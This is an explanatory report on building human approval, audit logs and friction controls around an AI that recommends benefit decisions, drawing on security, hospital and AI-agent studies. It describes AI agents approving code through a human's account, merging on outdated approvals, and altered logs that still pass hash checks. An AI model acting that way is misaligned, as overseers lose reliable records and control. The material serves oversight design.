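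The benefits office could let the AI request a missing payslip without approval, require a caseworker's approval for ordinary grants and refusals, and require approval from both a caseworker and a supervisor to stop a payment that a family already receives. Only preparatory steps, such as the payslip request, could go without approval, since Article 22 of the GDPR restricts refusals that nobody has approved. Reversibility also needs a practical definition, because a family may lose its home in the months before a tribunal reverses a wrongful refusal.

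A weakness in Fatouros and colleagues' design is that the main AI agent chooses the tier, partly on the basis of the confidence score. An AI that misreads an income may be very confident, so the errors that most need a second look could receive the least scrutiny. Fatouros and colleagues propose a test, not yet run when the paper appeared, in which the agent must score at least 0.9 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, averaged across the tiers. An agent could pass and still send some dangerous actions to the lowest tier. The office would do better to have the server choose the tier from facts such as the type of decision and the sum, and to let the AI move a claim to a higher tier but never to a lower one.

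### Absence, delegation and emergencies

If the office's only supervisor falls ill, exceptions pile up and families wait for money, although no wrong refusals go out. Appointing a deputy in advance is safer than letting the supervisor share her password or the administrator switch off the check. The deputy receives the supervisor role for fixed dates, after which the software removes it. If the deputy is normally a caseworker, she would break the static rule against holding both roles, so the office has to suspend her caseworker role or use the case-level rule to keep her from approving claims she has handled. It can also restrict her as it would a trainee, letting her finalise exceptions only up to a certain sum.

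Delegation to software also needs limits. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how AI agents act on people's behalf. They argue that in a well-designed chain of delegation, authority can only shrink as one party passes it to the next. A caseworker who asks an assistant to collect a claimant's documents should give it permission to read that claim, but not her rights to refuse the claim or open other people's.

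Some cases cannot wait for a deputy. If a claimant faces eviction tomorrow morning and no supervisor is on duty, the office may want to let a caseworker exceed her normal permissions, which is often called "break-glass" access. She could first have to name the claim and give a reason. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", which someone must follow before gaining access and which gives them an occasion to judge whether they need it. The emergency role could then expire after an hour, and the system could immediately notify a supervisor, who would have to review the payment the next day.

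Its permissions should also be narrow. Releasing one interim payment may be urgent, but a refusal can probably always wait until morning. Because this design relies partly on detecting misuse afterwards, the caseworker must not be able to delete the notification or the record. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a clever intruder can erase the traces of breaking into a computer, but not the damage from breaking into a filing cabinet.

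### Shared service accounts

Programs have accounts too, and developers may give several programs the same one to save effort. If the AI shares an account with the program that sends letters, it also gets that program's permission to issue refusals, regardless of what the permission table lists for the AI. This happens because the server grants rights to accounts and cannot distinguish between programs that share one. Giving each program its own account solves this.

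Even with that fix, the AI could finalise a claim through another program's authority. It might request a refusal from the letter program, which might check only that it has permission to send letters itself. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues argue that AI agents bring it back because the user who requests a task, the model that chooses the action and the program that holds the credentials may all be separate. To prevent this, the letter program should require the reference number of a decision that a caseworker finalised, and look it up before sending anything.

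### Administrators who can give themselves roles

Under the permission table, the administrator cannot finalise claims, but if she manages accounts, she may be able to make herself a caseworker. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could access a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

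A static rule against one person being both administrator and caseworker helps only if the administrator cannot delete the rule or create an account for an imaginary employee. The office can therefore separate the job of assigning roles from the job of running the software, and require a second person to confirm each new role. Sandhu (1998) describes ARBAC97, a family of models that covers who may assign users and permissions to roles. With the jobs separated this way, the administrator who wants the five-day timeout would have to persuade someone else to give it permission to finalise.

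These rights can be hard to audit. The 2001 proposal requires systems to list the users in each role, but makes listing a role's permissions optional because many established products could not do it. An auditor might therefore obtain a complete list of caseworkers without learning which other roles can finalise a claim.

Adding more rules to the software cannot fully control who finalises a decision, because somebody can always replace the program or edit the database. The office ultimately has to rely on measures outside the software, such as employment contracts or an outside body that holds a copy of the records.

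### What the check guarantees

If the server checks every route to finalising a claim, and nobody has tampered with the roles, the checks or the records behind them, then every request that finalised a claim came from an account that held the right role at the time. If the case-level rule applied, that account did not belong to any of the claim's authors.

The caseworker herself may not have made the request. A colleague may have used her unlocked computer, or an AI assistant that controls her browser may have pressed the button. The request carries the same account and role either way, so an office that forbids its AI to finalise claims also has to keep AI agents out of its caseworkers' sessions. Surapani and colleagues say that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a human, confirm that the action stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it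 afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

Nor does it follow that she read the file, because a bulk approval would pass every check.

Requiring two signatures does not guarantee that two people assess the case independently. Ferraiolo and colleagues say that separation of duties aims to make fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion, and they recommend choosing people with different skills or divergent interests to make collusion less likely. This is convincing for fraud, since a dishonest caseworker needs an accomplice, but much less so for errors. If the AI misreads an applicant's income, the caseworker may trust the AI and the supervisor may trust the caseworker, so a mistaken refusal goes out with two valid signatures and no collusion.

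## What do logged state transitions add?

A permission check tests whether an account may finalise a claim, but not whether earlier steps took place, such as a caseworker opening the file. To control the order of events, the benefits office can give every claim a status and let the server change it only in permitted ways. Computer scientists call this a state machine, and each recorded change of status is a logged state transition.

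### A benefits claim with six statuses

The six statuses are received, recommended, under review, decided, issued and reopened. The table lists every permitted move between them. For an exception, a supervisor takes the caseworker's place.

| Move | Who may make it | Condition | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received → recommended | AI service account | The required documents are in the file | The recommendation, the model version and the documents the AI read |
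| Recommended → under review | Caseworker | She did not help prepare the claim | Her name and role, and the time she opened the claim |
| Under review → received | Case management program | A new document has arrived | The document, and a note that the recommendation is out of date |
| Under review → decided | The same caseworker | The file has not changed since she opened it | Her decision, her reason and the evidence on her screen |
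| Decided → issued | Letter program | The letter matches a valid decision record | A copy of the letter and the time of dispatch |
| Issued → reopened | Supervisor | The claimant has appealed, or someone has reported an error | The grounds for reopening |
| Reopened → under review | Caseworker | She did not take the earlier decision | Her name and role, and a link to the earlier decision |

The caseworker finalises a claim by moving it to "decided", because the letter program then sends the letter without any further human choice.

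The table contains no move from "recommended" to "issued", and the server refuses any move not in the table. Indirect routes also require a person, because the only move into "issued" starts from "decided", the only move into "decided" starts from "under review", and only a caseworker or supervisor can put a claim under review.

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a similar workflow for insurers. The AI's work ends in a state called "Decision", which produces only a recommendation. A person has to authorise the move to "Record", where the decision becomes final. The AI's output format has no field for a binding action. Because the AI's final state is called "Decision", an auditor could easily mistake its entry for a person's.

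The office also has to specify what happens when nobody acts. The administrator's five-day timeout in effect adds a move from "recommended" to "issued". In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, the software terminates or holds an action when its approval request times out. Only holding is safe for benefit claims, because terminating a claim amounts to refusing it.

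Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue for building human checkpoints into a procedure in this way, because people become less vigilant when automation is usually right. They develop the idea for a research method that sorts passages of text into categories, and report no empirical test. Their argument is convincing about the order of steps, since even a tired caseworker has to open a claim before she can decide it. But the claim may be "under review" for only one second, so the checkpoint doesn't ensure that she reads it carefully.

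### What a useful record contains

For each decision, the office should record:

- the person who acted and the role she was using
- the time
- the AI's exact recommendation, and the version of the model and its instructions
- the evidence on the screen
- the decision
- the reason for it

This is more than Article 12 of the EU AI Act spells out. If the office discovers in June that an update in March made the AI misread weekly incomes, it can use the logged versions to find every affected claim. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model, prompt and settings were live at the time and who approved them, but organisations often scatter this information across several tools and email threads.

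*ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for AI agents that work with spatial data, records the evidence viewed and the exact revision authorised for each human approval. The benefits office should record separately which documents were in the file, which appeared on the screen and which the caseworker opened. It should also keep the AI's explanation, but only as a record of what she saw, because a language model's stated reasoning can misrepresent what produced its output, as Lehle and Kaesmayr note.

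The AI's draft and the caseworker's final version need separate fields. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) keeps them apart and lets an organisation search changes by model version and reviewer role. It also records whether the reviewer kept the decision and only improved the explanation. If the office counted every edited letter as an override, it would overstate how often caseworkers disagree with the AI.

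The decision field should allow only a few fixed values. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies twelve weeks of software development at Bashi AI, a London startup where AI agents write much of the code. An engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A caseworker who wants to refuse a claim unless a payslip arrives should have to request the payslip rather than add the condition to a refusal.

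The software should write each record when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that advises against reconstructing the record after the workflow is complete. The log should also include failed attempts. Fatouros and colleagues log every denial of access. The benefits office, for example, would want to know if somebody had tried forty times to issue letters without a decision.

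### Append-only storage and hash chaining

In an append-only log, the software can add entries but cannot change or delete them. To correct a mistake, it adds a new entry that refers to the old one. An administrator with direct access to the database might still edit an entry, but hash chaining makes such edits detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short string, the hash. Changing one letter of the text gives a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from its content together with the previous entry's hash:

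*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *entry*ⱼ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Schneier and Kelsey use a block of zeros in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, the AI recommends refusing claim 4127 | 0000 | 8f21 |
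| 2 | 10:15, caseworker Reed refuses claim 4127 | 8f21 | c07a |
| 3 | 10:16, the letter program issues the refusal | c07a | 51de |

Suppose the administrator later replaces "Reed" with "Shah" in entry 2. The entry's hash changes to, say, 3b94, which doesn't match the c07a stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, she has to recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, so the chain no longer ends in 51de. Anyone who noted 51de beforehand can tell that the log has changed.

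The protection therefore depends on someone outside the administrator's control keeping the latest hash. *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges that, without an outside copy, a person who controls the storage for its logging system can recalculate the whole chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because if the administrator deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI-generated genome designs for biosecurity risks, can therefore check its log against a separately stored hash and entry count.

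Somebody also has to carry out the comparison. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They also reduce the data needed for checking by arranging the hashes in a tree. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB with their tree, but could take 800 MB with an ordinary hash chain.

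The office can still delete old personal data from a chained log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, erases the encrypted details of old entries but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain remains verifiable.

### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was false when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding assistant in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the assistant's log, then made the assistant leave out the AI model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

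False entries also arise by accident. At Bashi AI, a script recorded that four code changes had passed their required tests because it read a summary status instead of the test results. Three had failed, and the test for the fourth had not started. If the benefits office's software wrote "evidence shown" whenever a page loaded, it would make a false entry each time a payslip failed to display, and the chain would preserve it.

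Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect alterations either. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and gave the altered and original versions to human annotators, three per version. By majority vote, the annotators judged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals to be altered. Comparing the assistant's log with a second one, which the researchers' own software kept outside the assistant, worked much better. In one set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

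The benefits office could use its postal contractor's records in the same way. If the contractor posted 412 refusals in March and the office's log contains 409 entries for issued refusals, three letters may have bypassed the state machine. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that such checks can disprove a claim more easily than they can support it. If the decision log is complete for the period, one refusal without a valid decision disproves the claim that a caseworker decided every refusal. To support the claim, the office needs evidence that it has found every refusal, which its own log cannot provide.

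### When the record has to be valid before the letter goes out

Most logs record events after they happen. A letter program can log "approved by Reed" beside each letter without ever checking whether Reed approved it. To prevent a wrong letter from going out, the program has to find a valid approval before sending it.

The approval also has to cover the current version. In less than three weeks, the platform at Bashi AI cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after someone approved it. It did this only on protected branches, the copies of the code that the rules covered. On unprotected branches, an AI agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds, and six of the approvals were for earlier versions. The agent broke no rule, and the combined change later passed the full check before it reached the main branch. But someone who only counted the approvals in the log could not tell that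 six of them were for earlier versions.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that makes approval a precondition for any action that is hard to reverse. Applied to a benefit refusal, it works as follows:

1. A component called the transaction manager opens a transaction for the claim. It fixes which version of the office's approval policy applies and which earlier records count.
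2. A validator checks the planned steps to make sure that every route to sending the letter includes the required approval.
3. The caseworker sees a fixed set of evidence, which the system stores. She approves the letter, edits it or rejects it.
4. The system adds her decision to an append-only approval ledger, with her identity and credentials, the time, the policy version, the stored evidence and a hash of the letter.
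5. The commit adapter, the component that performs the final action, compares the ledger record with the letter it is about to send. It sends the letter only if four conditions hold.

The adapter is the only component that holds the credential for sending letters, which might be a password or a digital key. The AI cannot skip the check because it has no other way to send anything. The four conditions are:

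- **Coverage.** The steps that the software actually took include the approval required for that route. An approval on another route does not count.
- **Same policy and records.** The caseworker decided under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start.
- **Same letter.** The letter's hash matches the one in the record. If the caseworker edited the draft, the record links the draft, her changes and the result.
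- **Valid reuse or automation.** If the approval reuses an earlier decision, the circumstances must match, the earlier reviewer's credentials must still be sufficient, and the system must add a new record that leads back to the original decision. If an automatic rule gave the approval, the checks declared for that rule must have passed.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the letter. Changing "€900" to "€90" after approval, for example, would break the third condition.

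Under the fourth condition, a record can be valid even if no person judged the case at hand. The approval policy can authorise a rule to approve without human review. A benefits office that wants a person to decide every refusal would have to exclude reuse and automatic rules from its policy.

### How Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design

Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public traces of past work: 33,056 code changes by AI agents, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 responses to an AI writing assistant's suggestions. Wherever a trace included the finished text or code, the reconstructed record reproduced its hash. The validator also made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans, some with missing or wrong approval steps.

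The researchers then estimated how many reviews people could have skipped. Reusing decisions when the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72% of writing reviews. The resulting decisions would have differed from the recorded human ones in 0.04%, 5.3% and 27.6% of all cases, respectively. Adding an automatic rule for short, low-risk translations raised the share of avoided translation reviews to 25% but doubled disagreement to 10.6%. In about 63% of the additional reviews it skipped, the human decision differed from the rule's. The ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreement to that rule, which is an advantage over a log that records only "approved". Some disagreements may not be errors, since an editor may change an acceptable translation to suit her taste.

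These results show little more than that the records can be constructed. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with a deployed approval system, and the traces contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so they had to invent it. They assume that only the adapter holds the credential, although many coding agents can access their user's credentials. The design also covers only one decision-maker per approval step, so it would need an extension to handle a payment that requires two signatures. They also acknowledge that a valid approval does not establish that the reviewer decided correctly.

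### A comparison on 36 simulated scenarios

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, compared a state machine with a scripted operator, though only in simulation. In their network security setting, an AI may recommend moving a policy from monitoring to raising alerts, or from alerts to blocking traffic. They ran each of 36 scenarios twice, with the same starting state, data, recommendation and simulated equipment. In one run, a state machine checked authorisation and evidence before each move, confirmed the result afterwards and reversed failed changes. In the other, a script imitated a cautious, hasty or ordinary operator.

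They scored each run from 0 to 1 on four components and averaged them.

| Component | Scripted operator | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability (what changed) | 0.472 | 0.972 |
| Accountability (who acted, and on what evidence) | 0.694 | 0.972 |
| Completeness of the record | 0.797 | 0.972 |
| Reliable reversal of failed changes | 0.917 | 0.972 |
| Average | 0.720 | 0.972 |

The state machine scored higher in 26 scenarios, tied in nine and lost in one. It lost S-024, in which someone without authentication tried to start blocking traffic. The state machine correctly refused but kept no record of the attempt, so it scored zero on the three record-keeping components. In S-036, slow equipment meant that reversing a failed change took about 121 seconds, past the 60-second limit. The scripted operator took about 144 seconds. The benefits office has a similar problem when it reopens a claim,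 because changing the claim's status does not bring back a letter already in the post.

The gap between the average scores probably overstates the benefit. Three of the four components measure record-keeping, which the state machine was built to do, and the scoring rules differed between the two procedures. Agbedo and Qu say their comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of governance. No people took part, and the AI's recommendations were fixed inputs, so the study provides no evidence about whether a state machine helps reviewers notice a wrong recommendation.

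### Signs of rubber-stamping

The same records can help a manager find caseworkers who accept recommendations without checking them. She can look at how long they took to decide a claim after opening it, whether several decisions share a timestamp, and whether anyone opened the payslip.

The time spent on each case can show that a reviewer did not read the file. Citing internal spreadsheets, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor described submitting fifty refusals in about ten seconds. Cigna (2023) called the portrayal inaccurate and said that the process used simple software, not AI, to match billing codes for common, low-cost procedures. Nobody can read a patient's file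 in 1.2 seconds, but the speed alone does not establish that the refusals were wrong.

An average can also hide bulk approval. Suppose a caseworker approves fifty claims in one ten-second batch and spends five minutes on each of ten others. Her average is about 50 seconds per claim, which may look acceptable, but her median is 0.2 seconds. The batch doesn't prove she rubber-stamped the claims, because she may have read the files earlier and saved the clicks for the end of the day. Some approvals are also quick because there is little to review. An engineer at Bashi AI said that re-approving code took "close to zero effort" after an update that left the proposed change untouched.

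Unopened evidence is a better sign that a check was skipped. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on each reading to see it, much as a caseworker has to open a payslip. In earlier studies with this kind of task, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked all the readings they needed. But the 2012 results suggest that some people look at contradictory readings without taking them in, which the paper compares to "looking-but-not-seeing". So a caseworker who never opened the payslip probably did not check the income, unless the figure appeared elsewhere on her screen. If she did open it, she may still have missed the mistake.

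Written comments are easy to count too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that the share of code changes with a written human review fell from about 39% to 21% at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Approvals without comment stayed at around 50%. But a reviewer may read carefully and approve without comment, or post a long comment that an AI wrote. An engineer at Bashi AI approved eight changes within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. One of the company's engineers told Manji that AI agents draft such reviews and that the engineer checks the findings before posting them.

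*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This conclusion is too strong for small samples. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, there is a 67% chance that a batch of 40 contains no errors, so a careful caseworker would have nothing to override. Over 1,000 claims, we would expect about ten errors, and a total lack of overrides would be hard to explain if the caseworker were reviewing the claims.

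All of these measures depend on the named person being the one who acted. At Bashi AI, 263 code changes entered the main branch under a rule that required approval from someone other than the author, and all of them complied. But the only approvals for 71 of them were submitted by an AI agent through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji sometimes made the decision and sometimes left it to the agent, and kept no record of which.

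A caseworker who knows what the manager counts can also improve her numbers without reading more. She can click through every document, paste in a standard reason or override a few recommendations at random. If the office requires at least ninety seconds per claim, she can leave the screen open while she does something else. The signs are therefore more useful for choosing which files a colleague should re-examine than as targets. Whether expecting such a check makes caseworkers more careful is a separate question.

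## Does making an action harder make it rarer?

A server that rejects a forbidden request stops it every time. Many controls on a caseworker's screen are weaker because they leave an action available and only add a click, a form or a phone call. Designers hope the extra effort will make people take the action less often.

Designers have long recommended such obstacles. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the term "forcing function" for a constraint that keeps people from taking the next step until they have completed the current one. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. The benefits office's software would have a forcing function if it disabled the "refuse" button until the caseworker had opened the payslip. Ka-Ping Yee, a computer security researcher, argued in 2002 that the most natural way to do a task should also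 be the secure way. A bulk approval button violates this principle because it makes approving claims unread the quickest way to clear the queue.

Criminologists have a similar idea called situational crime prevention, which Ronald Clarke developed. It changes the circumstances in which people offend instead of trying to change the people. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) describes it as raising the effort and risk of offending. For example, a steering lock makes a car harder to steal, and a camera makes the thief easier to catch. The paper adds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The office could make bulk approval harder by requiring a call to a supervisor, and riskier by having a colleague re-examine a random sample of the files. But a caseworker who approves claims unread is more likely to be tired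 than dishonest, and she may not be weighing risks at all.

### Six controls, ranked by how much they obstruct

The table applies six controls to a caseworker who wants to approve sixty claims at once.

| Control | What happens |
|---|---|
| Removed option | The screen has no bulk approval, and the server rejects bulk requests |
| Hard stop | The software refuses until a supervisor gives permission |
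| Required reason | She has to type a justification before she can continue |
| Soft stop | A message interrupts her, and she clicks "continue" |
| Default | The software opens one claim at a time unless she changes the setting |
| Warning | A note beside the button advises against it, and she can ignore it |

A control that obstructs people more does not always change their behaviour more. Defaults are the clearest example, because people often leave them unchanged. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* (Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger, 2020) describes a case in which the pre-selected blood test on an ordering screen changed by accident to a more detailed version. Doctors could still choose the simpler test, but costs rose by an average of $293 a day. In another case, default settings for specialised HIV tests added between $14,000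 and $96,000 to laboratory costs within six months.

Researchers also name these controls inconsistently. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as one that prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the same term for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. Under the first definition, an alert that the prescriber could get past by clicking "yes" would be a soft stop. Before copying a hard stop that worked elsewhere, an office should therefore find out exactly what it blocked.

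### Hard stops in hospitals

Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors order drugs and tests through software that can interrupt an order and record what the doctor does next. In most of these studies, a doctor proposes the action and the software interrupts it, so the studies measure how obstacles affect people's actions, not how well people review an AI's advice.

Powers and colleagues reviewed the studies of hard stops. According to a summary by TechTarget, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how hospitals delivered care found an improvement in whatever the hard stop targeted. Half of the studies that measured patients' health also found benefits. Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops worked better in three of them. That result supports the ranking in the table, but four comparisons are too few to show how much better hard stops usually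 are.

A trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia measured the size of the effect in one case and also revealed a drawback. Brian Strom and colleagues studied orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the two drugs together can cause severe bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a near-hard stop or to standard practice. Under the near-hard stop, a doctor could not continue with the order without calling the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes.

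The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and produced 342 alerts. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that the desired response followed 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The obstacle had a large effect, although doctors in the near-hard-stop group still reordered the drug after more than 40% of alerts.

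The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none of them came to harm. The hospitals abandoned the alert, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website. The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem, because it counted any failure to reorder the drug within ten minutes as the "desired" response, even when the patient needed the drug.

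A parallel trial with 1,963 clinicians tested a weaker control on a different drug combination, warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group received an alert that required a response, and the other received an ordinary passive alert. Requiring a response made no detectable difference to what the clinicians ordered. The two trials differed in the drugs as well as the alerts, but together they suggest that an extra click deters clinicians much less than a phone call does.

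### When a block is worth its cost

Hospitals can also remove an option from the menu. Lewkowicz and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of how decision support in electronic health records affected costs. In some of these, hospitals took a laboratory test off the ordering menu or made doctors call the laboratory director to get it. They report that removing test orders reduced testing and spending in every such study. One study compared two ways of preventing duplicate tests: a hard stop saved $16.08 per alert, while a "smart alert" saved $3.52. Most of the 27 studies left out the cost of introducing the software, so the net savings were probably smaller.

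A test that a hospital avoids is a gain only if the patient didn't need it. Suppose that staff take some action wrongly *W* times a year and for good reason *G* times. A control prevents a share *a* of the wrong uses and a share *b* of the good ones. If each wrong use does harm *H* and each prevented good use does harm *D*, the control is worth having only if

*aWH* > *bGD*

leaving aside the time it takes up. Moving from a soft stop to a hard stop usually raises both *a* and *b*. In the warfarin trial, *a* rose a great deal, but *D* was potentially very large because a delayed antibiotic can endanger a patient.

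For the benefits office, bulk approval of refusals is a good candidate for removal because caseworkers hardly ever have a good reason to refuse sixty claims at once. A hard stop on payments to claimants with a missing payslip is much riskier. It would prevent some overpayments, but an eligible family could lose its home while the caseworker waits for a supervisor to answer the phone. If the office still wants the hard stop, it should record how many payments the stop prevents, how long caseworkers wait for permission, and what happens to the claims they abandon.

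### Warnings that people click through

Warnings and soft stops are easier to introduce because they rarely block a legitimate action. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing. The alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them (84%), but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which were more rigorous than the other 56 studies. Most of those 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. If a hospital introduces an antibiotic alert in spring, for example, prescriptions may fall simply because fewer patients have chest infections.

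The review provides little evidence that interrupting doctors is necessary. All four studies of passive alerts, which require no response, found a benefit. But none was a randomised trial, and counting successful studies does not show which kind of alert had the larger effect.

*The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies in primary care and found weaker results. These studies used health record software to discourage care with little or no benefit, such as antibiotics for viral infections. Alerts clearly succeeded in 12 of 28 studies, had mixed results in 5 and had no effect in 5. The other 6 did not test for statistical significance or reported no figures. Changes to order sets and lists of preferred orders, which make some orders quicker to place than others, succeeded in 5 of 13 studies.

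Doctors override most drug safety alerts, meaning that they go ahead despite the alert. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found override rates between 49% and 96%. This is compatible with the finding that alerts often help. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, the other 100 may still have stopped some dangerous prescriptions. Overrides can also be appropriate. In one set of hospital data, doctors overrode almost three-quarters of alerts, and about 40% of those overrides were inappropriate. The rest were reasonable responses to alerts that did not fit the patient.

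People who see frequent irrelevant alerts can learn to dismiss the important ones too, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. If the benefits office showed a warning on every refusal, its caseworkers would probably soon click through without reading it. A warning that appeared only when the AI's income figure differed from the employer's might get more attention.

The way a screen presents choices also affects which one people take. In 2015 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google published experiments with the warning Chrome showed when it could not establish a secure connection. Their new design gave the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The share of users who turned back rose by more than 20 percentage points, although the researchers largely failed in their other aim of helping users understand the threat. The same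 technique would be harmful on a review screen with a large "accept" button and a hidden "disagree" link, because caseworkers would agree more often whether or not the AI was right.

### When disagreeing is the harder choice

In many review systems, accepting an AI's answer takes one click, while rejecting it means supplying a better answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how this extra work affects reviewers. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure attributed to an AI, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the participant judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves to control which were wrong and how.

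They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants were told about a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance only on the last seven tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. The extra work of supplying a value led participants to reject fewer wrong figures, which lowered the catch rate, and fewer correct ones, which lowered the false override rate.

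Accuracy did not fall. In the unadjusted comparison, participants who had to supply a value were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. Beck and colleagues then ran a regression that adjusted for sex, ethnicity, age, attitudes to AI and time spent. They again found that the requirement reduced rejections, but they found no effect on accuracy, because fewer false rejections offset the missed errors. In the abstract, they correctly emphasize that people accepted more wrong answers, but a reader could easily conclude from this that overall performance got worse.

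Unchanged accuracy in an experiment where the AI gets four of seven figures wrong would not reassure a benefits office, where AI errors are much less common. Suppose a similar requirement lowered the catch rate by 6 percentage points and the false override rate by 8. In the experiment, the two changes would cancel out exactly. Among 1,000 claims with 100 wrong recommendations, reviewers would miss 6 more errors but make 72 fewer mistaken overrides, so accuracy would rise by 6.6 percentage points. Claimants could still be worse off if the 6 missed errors were wrongful refusals and most of the 72 avoided mistakes would have been small overpayments.

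How well people detected errors depended heavily on the type of error:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A number that broke the task's definition rules | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two types by comparing the figure with the table, but they had to understand the rules to catch the third. When a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, only 21% judged it correctly. A simpler rejection form would not help someone who cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Caseworkers may likewise notice a mistyped income more easily than a misapplied rule about which income counts.

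Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a clear effect. But participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants and could not assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may not be the cause of these differences.

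The participants were paid volunteers doing a short, unfamiliar task, and they lost no money if they were wrong. Professional reviewers may be more willing to do extra work to correct a mistake, or less willing at the end of a long day. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct those the first group rejects. In the benefits office, a caseworker could reject a recommendation with one click and pass the claim to a colleague, who would work out the right figure. This would take more staff time per rejected claim, but caseworkers couldn't save themselves work by agreeing with the AI.

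### Taking a shortcut away from AI agents

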